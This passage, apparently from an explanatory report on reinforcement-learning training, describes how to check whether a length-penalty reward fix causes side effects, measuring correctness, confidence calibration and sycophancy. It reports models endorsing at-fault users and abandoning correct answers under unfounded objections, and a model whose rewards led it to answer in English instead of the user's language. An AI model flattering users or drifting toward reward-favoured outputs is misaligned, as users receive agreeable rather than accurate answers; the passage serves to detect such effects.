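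During a longer run, one way to do this is to continue from the same checkpoint twice, once with the old reward and once with the new one. The two branches should receive the same prompts and the same number of steps. The following measures could then show what the fix changed:

- **Correctness.** The policy answers factual questions in its own words, since the multiple-choice test missed the damage in the GRPO experiment. For essays, people or a held-out judge can check the claims.
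- **Confidence.** The policy states how sure it is of each answer. Average confidence should not rise unless accuracy does, and correct answers should still receive higher confidence than wrong ones.
- **Sycophancy.** The policy answers a question, the user objects without giving a good reason, and the developer counts how often the policy abandons a correct answer.

A length penalty could also favour sycophancy, because agreement can be shorter than disagreement. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a personal conflict. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and prompt. In the GRPO experiment, however, the rate at which the policy gave in to users did not change significantly.

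If correctness falls, the developer can repeat the short run with a weaker correction. For example, if the full correction lowers accuracy by four points but half the correction raises it by two, the developer can use the weaker one. If every strength lowers accuracy, the correction is probably removing useful detail along with the padding, and the developer needs a judge that can distinguish between them.

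These checks can only rule out side effects among the features the developer measures. In the released version of Gnani.AI's model, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks improved mathematics and science, but no reward required answers in the user's language. When the policy had to extract information from texts in Indian languages, the share of its answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. A person reading a few samples would notice such a change, even if nobody had thought to measure it.
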